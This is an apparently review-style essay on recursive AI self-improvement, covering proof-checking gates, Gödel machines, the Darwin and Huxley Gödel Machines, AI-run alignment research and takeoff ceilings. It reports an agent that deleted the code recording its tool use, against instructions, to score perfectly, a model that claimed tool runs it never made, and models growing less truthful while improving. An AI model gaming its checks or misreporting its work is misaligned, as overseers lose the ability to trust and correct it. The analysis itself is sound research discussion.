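The gate accepts all five updates because each raises the measured score by one. The measured score rises from 0 to 5, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A team that tuned its software to a timed benchmark could make the same mistake.

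Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. With a limit long enough for the slow tasks, version 0 would score 10 and version 1 would score 9, so the gate would reject the first update.

In this example, the true score also cannot keep falling while the measured score rises. Every task that a program solves within the time limit counts towards both scores, so the true score can never be lower than the measured score. The two are equal at version 5, so any further rise in the measured score must also raise the true score. Version 5 is the best of the six for someone who needs every answer within the limit. A test that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous, because the measured score can keep rising while the true score falls to zero.

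### The Gödel machine

A test can stay sound without a time limit on what it judges if it accepts only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) designed a complete AI on this principle in *Gödel Machines*.

The machine divides its computing time between two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function assigns a value to whatever may happen during the rest of the machine's lifetime, taking into account the resources used by computation, including the proof search.

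The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that switching to a particular new program now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current one. Keeping the current program would mean continuing to search, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites "globally optimal". His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak, because false statements can still be provable from consistent axioms. For the rewrites to be as good as the machine has proved them to be, whatever the axioms imply about the machine and its environment must also be true.

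The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including its proof searcher, and even its utility function if the new one is better by the standard of the old one. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a life of 100 years proves that it will earn more in total if it spends ten of them building faster hardware.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that, by Gödel's theorem, even a machine with unlimited computing power "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs require more time or memory than it has. He adds that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This underrates people, who often adopt unproven improvements after trying them out.

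Finding the first proof could take an extremely long time. The initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if that program needs only one second to produce its proof, the search could take 10²⁰ seconds, or about three trillion years. The machine may find a way to speed up the searcher, but only after it has found at least one proof.

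The Löbian obstacle is a further difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But to prove this, the machine would normally have to prove that its own axioms are sound, which it can't do. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has to reject a faster suggester for this reason.

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) object in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that the machine can never get beyond what follows from its starting axioms. That is slightly too strong, because the machine may also record the contents of its memory as theorems, including its observations of the world. This lets it learn new facts, but it cannot adopt a stronger principle of reasoning that its axioms do not justify.

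### What a proof-checking gate misses

Moser and colleagues show that any sound gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements, whichever fixed proof system it uses. The argument for their simple score goes like this:

1. A program can list every pair (p, q) that the gate would accept with some proof, by trying all pairs with all possible proofs.
2. Suppose the gate missed no improvement. Take q to be a program that outputs 1. The list would then include (p, q) for every program p that scores 0.
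3. This would give a way to confirm that any failing program fails. Running a program already confirms success, so together they would determine the score of every program.
4. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can do this, so the gate misses at least one improvement.
5. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the list by hand, and the same contradiction would follow. So it misses infinitely many.

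The difficulty comes entirely from the old program, p. A record of the new program q's run proves that q outputs 1, but if p runs forever, no amount of running it can confirm that it will never output 1. If people already know that p fails, for example because it halted with the wrong output, a proof exists for every improvement on it.

This includes the candidate that defeats ordinary gates. Suppose q runs the gate with one particular proof, and the gate rejects that proof. Then q outputs 1, and a record of that run is a new proof, which the gate will accept. An ordinary gate gives each candidate a single verdict, but a proof-checking gate can accept a program it previously rejected if it is given a new proof.

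With more demanding scores, the new program's score again becomes hard to verify. If a program has to work on every input, no record of a run can prove that it does, and some programs work on every input even though the gate's axioms do not imply that they do.

Schmidhuber had anticipated an objection from Rice's theorem. He replied that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life will encounter only a limited number of events. This is a good reply to the claim that a Gödel machine could prove only trivial improvements. But the proofs may still be long, and their length matters more when the machine's life is limited.

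### Certifying that a system is general

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue against self-improvement that depends on certification. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that is competent at a very wide range of tasks. Majumdar defines it relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. An agent must satisfy nine axioms, the first of which is that it performs well enough on a large enough share of tasks.

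Majumdar's main theorem on this subject is that no program can correctly decide, for every agent within the budget, whether that agent is an AGI. He concludes that an AI cannot certify itself or its successor as an AGI, and that plans for recursive self-improvement that rely on such certificates are "ill-posed".

The proof applies Rice's theorem to agents with a limited budget, but the theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever. The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that first run some arbitrary program x, which may never halt. An agent with a limited budget has to stop when the budget runs out, so its behaviour shows only whether x halts within that budget, which anyone can check by running x.

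Other work confirms that the restriction matters. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that exhaustive checking can decide behavioural properties of programs with limits on their steps and states. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out which properties are decidable in various restricted classes of programs that always halt. In such a class, running a program decides whether it outputs 1 on input 0. Hoyrup also found decidable properties that no finite number of outputs could settle alone. The program's text helps because it limits how complex the outputs can become.

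Majumdar's conclusion might still be true for some infinite sets of tasks, because even programs that always halt can have undecidable properties. For example, no procedure can decide for every such program whether it outputs 0 on all inputs. But approximate certification is often possible in principle. If a certifier can calculate how likely each task is and simulate the agent on it, it can work through the tasks until those left have a total probability of at most 0.1%. This gives the agent's success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. The certifier can then certify any agent that clears the threshold by more than that, and leave agents closer to the threshold undecided.

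A second argument in the paper is also invalid. Majumdar claims that no sound formal theory can contain a formula that is provable for exactly the agents that are AGIs, because one could then decide whether any agent is an AGI by searching for a proof or a disproof. But the assumption guarantees proofs only for agents that are AGIs, not disproofs for the others, so the search might never end. Halting is a counterexample, because a sound theory of arithmetic proves "this program halts" for exactly the programs that halt, yet halting is undecidable.

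Even a valid version of the main theorem would not stop an AI from certifying one particular successor. Good's argument requires only that each machine design a better one, which it can do without proving that its successor satisfies nine axioms of generality. Majumdar limits the conclusion to schemes that rely on self-certification and accepts that an agent may improve its measured performance, so the paper does not support a ceiling on capability.

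### Verifying safety across rewrites

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. In his model, a fixed rule turns each program into its next version, and whether a program is safe depends only on its behaviour. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. He explains that this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same status.

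He then concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. If so, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he calls narrow AI, could receive lasting certification.

This does not follow, as his own example shows. In it, a program counts as safe if it halts on every input. The rewrite keeps the program's behaviour on the input 0 and makes it run forever on all others, so the next version is always unsafe. A one-line algorithm can therefore predict correctly that a program known to be safe will become unsafe. But no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it was safe before the rewrite.

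A system can also keep changing and stay certifiably safe. For example, an AI mathematician could print a statement only after a fixed program has checked its proof. Each rewrite may replace the methods for finding proofs, but not the checker or its control over the printer. Every version then prints only proven statements, although later versions may prove theorems that earlier ones could not. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted rewrites can avoid his theorem, though it somewhat reduces the system's ability to improve. That concession undermines the claim that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates.

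His theorem about practical tests is correct but narrower than he suggests. It covers a verifier that checks a program on only finitely many inputs at each stage and approves it whenever it behaves correctly on them. A series of programs can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere, and the verifier will approve every one. This is a real danger for anyone who relies on tests alone.

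Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program's code. If a program doubles its input, for example, a verifier can prove from the code alone that the output is even for every whole number.

The same point counters his argument that only another AGI could supervise an AGI, so every supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. A proof checker is a short, fixed program that can check proofs from a system far more capable than itself. The series of supervisors can therefore end with the checker, at least for properties that the supervised system can prove.

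### Missing some improvements

A test that cannot recognise every improvement can still recognise some. Suppose that one in 100 proposed changes is an improvement, and that a sound gate recognises only one improvement in 1,000. From a million proposals, it will accept about ten improvements and miss about 9,990. If each of the ten makes the system 5% better, the system ends up about 63% better.

A test that misses some improvements can still approve an endless series of others. Imagine a program that stores the factors of large numbers in a table. Its test accepts a new version only if the table keeps all the old entries and adds a new one, whose factors are checked by multiplying them. The test would reject a much better new method of factoring, because it rejects every program that is not a table. But there are always more numbers to factor, so it can keep approving larger tables indefinitely.

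The example also shows that an endless series of improvements need not lead to anything remarkable. A gate may accept small gains but reject the change that would matter most, and a system that relied on it could stall in practice. Whether this happens depends on the particular gate and changes, which the worst-case theorems don't describe. Developers can also replace an obstructive gate with one that may accept the changes it rejected.

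A statistical result that doesn't depend on self-reference comes closer to a limit on progress. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe from features that both kinds can share. To keep its total risk finite over an unlimited number of rounds, the gate must become stricter over time. Scrivens proves that if the risk in round n falls like a power of n, fast enough for the total to be finite, then the probabilities of accepting a good change in each round also add up to a finite total.

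For example, suppose the risk in round n is proportional to 1/n² and the chance of accepting a good change is 1/n¹·⁵. Even if every round offers a good change, the gate will accept only about 2.6 of them on average, however long it runs.

This limit is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to improve itself indefinitely at a strictly limited total risk. However, it restricts the number of accepted changes, not how much each one achieves. It also doesn't apply to a developer who tolerates a small constant risk per round, though that risk adds up. Scrivens also proves that a gate can escape the limit by verifying changes instead of classifying them. His verifier accepts some good changes at no risk, such as those so close to a version known to be safe that the difference cannot be dangerous.

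Theorems about perfect tests can even imply that improvement is always possible. A perfect size-optimising compiler would turn every program into the shortest equivalent program. It would reduce every program that runs forever without output to a one-instruction loop, and so would solve the halting problem. No such compiler can exist, so for every correct compiler there is some program that another correct compiler could make shorter. Programmers can therefore always write a better compiler, though the gains may become too small to be worth the effort.

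## Whether improvement needs proof or self-understanding

Programmers improve compilers without a perfect test of which compiler is better, and usually without proving that a change is an improvement. They make a change, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. If an AI can improve itself in the same way, the theorems about proof and self-models limit how certain it can be that a change is good, but they don't prevent the change from working.

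The opposing view is that trial and measurement work only for a while, or only with outside help. Any unproved change may contain an error that the tests miss, and later changes then build on that error. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained self-improvement needs a good self-model. They add that a system without one cannot foresee the later effects of a change, so it is limited to shallow changes. They also point out that even the most sophisticated self-improving systems depend on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and other criteria that people designed.

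Both views could be partly right. A system might improve a great deal by trial and error, then stall or go wrong once its tests stopped being informative.

### Evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without proving anything and without a model of the organisms it changed. Mutations that help their carriers survive and reproduce tend to spread, even though nobody checks them in advance. So intelligence can increase without proof or self-understanding.

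The example has limits, because evolution is not a mind redesigning itself, and it took billions of years. It also had a test that nobody had to choose and whose meaning never changed, since a line of organisms either leaves descendants or dies out. AI developers have to choose a test, and it may not match what they want.

Evolution also illustrates the danger of unproved changes. Selection removes mutations that do serious harm but often leaves those that do very little. In a small population that reproduces without sex, slightly harmful mutations can build up until every individual carries some, a process called Muller's ratchet. This happens much more slowly in a large population, because some individuals escape each new mutation. Keeping many variants also protects self-modifying programs.

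### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the demand for proof, which they considered impossible to meet in practice. Their system consists of coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The first agent had only two simple tools. Each round then went like this:

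1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few working children raise an agent's chances, but no agent with room to improve has a chance of zero.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

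After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The language model inside the agents, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same throughout. The agents changed their tools and working methods. For example, they learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

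Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the system. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

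When the first agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, and letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. The extra 11 points are some evidence that the improvement was recursive, although most of the gain did not depend on recursion. The version without an archive made almost no progress, because one bad change handicapped every later agent. Critics of unproved changes predict this build-up of errors, and the archive largely prevented it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them before they led to it.

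The agents were not good at predicting the effects of their changes. Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. But the agents used some information about themselves, since they worked on their own code and on problems found in their own records. The experiment therefore shows that a program can improve without proof and with a poor self-model, but not that it can improve with no self-model at all.

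Selection by test scores also exaggerated the gains. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by only about one percentage point when both ran on a Claude model instead of the model used in the search.

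### Better ways to choose and test agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that good programmers are also good at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation for the Darwin Gödel Machine was 0.285, so an agent's score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

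Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. This estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with the best later score, after they excluded the results that would have revealed that score. On the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose from 40% to 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine from 40% to 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so the agent had not just adapted to the tasks used in the search.

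Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew exactly how good an agent's descendants would become could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assumed that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. No real system has this knowledge, so the theorem describes what the estimate is meant to approximate and does not guarantee that any particular change is good.

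In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change, and no agent could alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) removed this restriction, so agents can also change how they improve themselves.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) went further and let the system improve some of its own tests. The system evolves programmers together with reviewers that grade their work. The reviewer stays the same for a period, and a new one replaces it only if the new one does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, because they are no longer comparable.

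On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent from the system with evolving reviewers passed 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used. A comparison system with fixed tests reached 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% at the same effort setting. The comparison system stopped finding better agents partway through its run, while the other kept improving. Both systems used the same language model and outside tests, so a more informative way of judging agents was enough to get past the plateau, and the plateau was not a limit on what such agents could do to their own code.

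### AI systems that do AI research

These coding agents leave their language models unchanged. Building a better model takes research, and AI systems now do much of that too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks productivity almost certainly rose by less than that.

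Anthropic asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative than the figure of 52.

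In another experiment, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

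Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the broadest test so far, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training methods, tried them and shared the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

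The researchers took several precautions against misleading scores. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program did the scoring. Another AI system read each method's code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Each behaviour also had one benchmark that the agents did not know about.

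The leading methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour on these hidden benchmarks, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

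Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents' method was the best of about 150 they tried. But improvement by trial and error relies on being able to try that many methods. The agents proved nothing about their methods, and they did not need to understand themselves, because they were changing other models. An AI could use the same procedure on a model that was going to replace it.

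### Whether hidden errors add up

The basic argument against relying on tests is that small risks add up over many rewrites. This applies equally to corrupted goals and to faults that the tests miss. How much damage those faults do depends on how the developers measure progress and what they don't measure.

Inaccurate scores don't always cause a steady decline. Suppose a team records one score for each version, never more than a point from the truth, and accepts a version only if its recorded score is higher than that of the last accepted version. After 1,000 accepted changes, the recorded score is still higher than at the start, so the true score can have fallen by at most two points. If the team measures both versions again for every comparison, each change could lower the true score by up to two points, and ten changes could lower it by twenty. Iacob and colleagues prove the two-point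 limit for replacing a reviewer once, and they compare all reviewers on the same fixed examples.

This protection covers only what the score measures. A blog post also called *When AI Builds Itself* describes SAHOO, a 2026 study of self-improving models in which a model could get better at writing code while becoming less truthful. Developers who looked only at the code would have seen steady progress. Most of the useful gains came in the first few rounds, and after about five to eight rounds, further gains came with much larger losses in alignment.

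Proof would not solve this problem by itself. A Gödel machine whose utility function rewards good code and ignores truthfulness could prove that a change would increase its utility, then become less truthful by making it. It would be like the programs whose true score falls while their measured score rises. Developers can test for truthfulness or add it to the utility function, but only if someone thinks to do so.

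Proof has an advantage for properties that people can state exactly and that must never fail. For example, a proof that no version can switch off its own monitoring would hold even in situations that no test had covered. This is a good reason to want proof for some parts of a system, but it does not show that the rest needs proof to improve.

### Where improvement has stalled or gone wrong

The best evidence for a limit comes from studies of language models that try to correct their own answers without outside feedback. Zhang and colleagues review several of these studies. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, has a model criticize and rewrite its own answer, and the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not reliably fix their own reasoning errors without outside information and often made their answers worse.

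A plateau like this can arise without self-reference. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and in each round of revision it corrects 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. The share of right answers then rises towards two-thirds and levels off there, because at that point the model spoils as many answers as it corrects. The same would happen if it revised somebody else's answers at these rates. If an outside check identified the right answers, the model would leave those alone, and the share would keep rising as long as it kept correcting 10% of the rest.

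Another study in the review, by Qu and colleagues, found that models often failed to correct a mistake even after being told where it was. Those models lacked the ability to solve the problem, which is a different weakness from being unable to detect their own errors. All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Claude is also weak at deciding what to try next in research, according to Anthropic's study of real research sessions. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, another Claude model that could see how the session ended judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step to be better 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

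This weakness has little to do with self-reference, since the models were judging research plans rather than themselves. It is hard to tell whether a plan will work before trying it, and the researchers in these sessions sometimes chose the wrong direction too. Chen and colleagues' agents still succeeded because they could test their ideas and discard the failures. Poor judgement will matter more when each experiment takes months or costs millions of dollars.

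Gaming a test comes closer to self-reference. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used their system to tackle a fault in which the language model wrote that it had run a tool when it had not. Their scoring program checked the model's own text for markers that the agent's code recorded whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in that text meant that the model had made up the tool use. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault by deleting the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them. Another agent reduced the fault without gaming the test and scored 1.67 out of 2.

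The agent could cheat because part of the test was inside the code it was allowed to edit. This is a kind of self-reference, but unlike the candidate that defeats every gate, this agent would have lost its advantage if the developers had moved the recording out of its reach. Hiding the scoring code from agents also made cheating less common. Chen and colleagues kept both the scoring and the hidden test data outside their agents' control.

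Iacob and colleagues found another bias when they evolved AI reviewers of scientific papers. The reviewer from their comparison system accepted papers by AI systems 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as papers by people. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both groups at similar rates and was right about 80% of the time, though it was less accurate overall than the lenient reviewer. Better examples thus corrected a fault in how the reviewers judged papers.

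### An experiment to separate the causes

The restricted versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot show whether self-reference causes a plateau. When the first agent makes every change, agents no longer edit themselves, but the editor also stops getting better. To separate these effects, researchers could start two lines of agents from the same program and have each line edit the other's code. Both lines would still become better editors, but no agent would change itself.

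The experiment would need three arrangements. In the first, each line edits itself. In the second, two lines with the same language model edit each other. In the third, the two lines use different language models of similar ability, because agents with the same model may overlook the same mistakes. Researchers would run each arrangement twice, once using reliable outside tests to decide which changes to keep and once letting the agents decide. They would then score every agent on a large set of tasks not used in the search.

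| Result | Most likely cause of the plateau |
|---|---|
| Lines that edit each other do better than lines that edit themselves, even with the same model | Self-reference |
| Editing each other helps only when the models differ | Shared blind spots |
| Outside tests help, but it makes no difference who edits whom | Poor measurement |
| All lines stall at about the same level | Limits of the language models or the tasks |

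A similar comparison would work for gaming, where only some agents could edit the code that records their test results. If cheating disappeared among the agents without access, the cause would be access to that code rather than something inherent in self-modification.

Each arrangement would need several runs because chance affects the results. In three Polyglot runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the final scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With similar variation, ten runs of each arrangement would usually be enough to detect a difference of three points. Sixty runs on SWE-bench at the 2025 price would cost about $1.3 million. Polyglot would be much cheaper, since testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench.

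## Whether a ceiling would slow a takeoff

Even if something eventually stops AI systems from improving, they might still pass human level within months and end up far above it. A ceiling would keep a takeoff small only if it were near human level, and the climb to a distant ceiling would be gradual only if growth slowed long before reaching it. A proof that a ceiling exists is not evidence that either condition holds.

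### The case for an upper bound

Some tasks have a ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, a player with a perfect strategy never loses, and more intelligence can't improve on that. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it takes far too much computation. Better chess programs can get closer to perfect play without reaching it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considers whether intelligence as a whole has such a ceiling.

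Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. The score lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but its decisions are not computable, so real machines can only approach that score.

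This gives the score a ceiling, but any average with a fixed maximum has one. Suppose one agent fails at 1% of its tasks and another at 0.01%. Their success rates differ by less than one percentage point, yet the first fails 100 times as often. Hutter points out that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) removes the ceiling. On that scale, success rates of 99% and 99.99% become 100 and 10,000. He finds the original scale more plausible, but adds that a tiny advantage near the top could decide which agent survives or gains power.

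Hutter doubts that people are close to the ceiling, although he cannot rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he knows of no good argument that the series ends with people. Chalmers (2010) adds in *The Singularity* that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to an upper limit. Programs now beat the best human players at chess and Go by a wide margin, which supports both arguments.

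Improvement could also stop well below the limit of intelligence itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the resources of one solar system, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the available training data, and weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Some of these might lie fairly near human level for some abilities. But none of the self-referential arguments places its ceiling at a level that anyone could compare with human ability, and Alexander's declining chains have no finite limit on their length.

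### Proportional returns

Even without a nearby ceiling, a takeoff needs improvements that build on one another. Chalmers sets out Good's argument in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

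Each premise assumes that nothing prevents people or AI systems from using their abilities to build better AI. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. Salib gives an example of this when he argues that an AI would fear its successor.

The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can design one that is 10% more intelligent, the gains compound, and the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the system that started the series. The thesis therefore only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

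Chalmers suggests that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21%, however many generations follow, so the ceiling is just above the starting point. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the total is about 165%.

Progress can be slow even without a ceiling. Suppose each generation n improves capability by 10% divided by n, so the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Capability then grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double. So refuting every argument for a ceiling would not show that a takeoff would be fast.

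Chalmers answers that small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example is Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, when an average person's would have led to nothing important. This is good evidence that the returns to greater design ability can be high at some point, but it doesn't show that they stay high after designers have made the easier discoveries.

The argument for a takeoff also works without a single measure of intelligence. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of that ability, and other important abilities that rise along with it. A ceiling can therefore stop the takeoff only if it limits an ability that drives the process. Alexander's scale measures the ability to certify other reasoners, which probably doesn't drive a takeoff, since developers already improve AI systems without that ability.

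### A near ceiling and a distant one

Suppose an AI starts at human level, defined as a capability of 1, and would double its capability every six months without a ceiling. A simple way to add a ceiling K is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where A is the current capability. A ceiling of 2 halves the initial growth rate. With a ceiling of 1,000, an AI 32 times as capable as a human still grows at about 97% of the rate it would have without a ceiling.

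Growth can also slow much earlier on the way to the same ceiling if the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings left. A ceiling of 1,000 times human level is about ten doublings above human level, so the growth rate has halved by the time capability reaches 32 times human level.

| Time | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 1,000, late slowing | Ceiling of 1,000, early slowing | No ceiling |
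|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.9 | 15.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 60 | 23 | 64 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 506 | 79 | 1,024 |

With a ceiling of 2, the takeoff is nearly over after two years. With a ceiling of 1,000 and late slowing, growth in the first two years is almost the same as with no ceiling. If growth slows early under the same ceiling, capability is 79 by the fifth year instead of 506. Even with early slowing, the AI is nearly ten times as capable as a human after two years.

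In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) built a computer model that makes rapid progress even though it has a ceiling. The model contains a fixed set of programs, one of which is the best. Each program proposes others at random, with its own probabilities, and the system switches to a proposed program if that program is expected to need fewer steps than the current one to reach the best program.

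With about a million programs, the current program's rank improved exponentially until some runs reached the best program. But Wang had to calculate all the scores in advance, which took longer than checking every program. The model therefore shows that improvement can stay fast almost up to a ceiling if the system has an excellent measure of progress, but not how a real system could get such a measure.

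### Benthall's limits on prediction

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that self-improvement would run into resistance too soon for an explosion. The argument starts from an equation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might also rise in proportion to intelligence, because the easiest improvements come first. In that case the two effects cancel out, and intelligence eventually rises by a constant amount per year.

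Benthall is right that nobody should assume constant recalcitrance. However, steady growth can be fast. An AI that gained the equivalent of one human's capability each week would be more than 50 times as capable as a human after a year.

To estimate recalcitrance, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost every kind of intelligent behaviour requires. A system that predicts by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence) could improve in four ways:

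- It could calculate more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because a prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn.
- It could get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

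Benthall concludes that the barriers to improvement through better algorithms alone are too high for an intelligence explosion. That conclusion doesn't follow from the limits on accuracy and speed, because resistance to further improvement becomes infinite only at the limit itself. Similarly, nothing can fly faster than light, but that limit doesn't constrain aircraft design. A takeoff depends on how hard it is to improve systems around human level and some way above it.

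AI systems do not seem to be near the limits of their hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites recent estimates suggesting that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, which is more than a sixfold improvement per year on the same chips.

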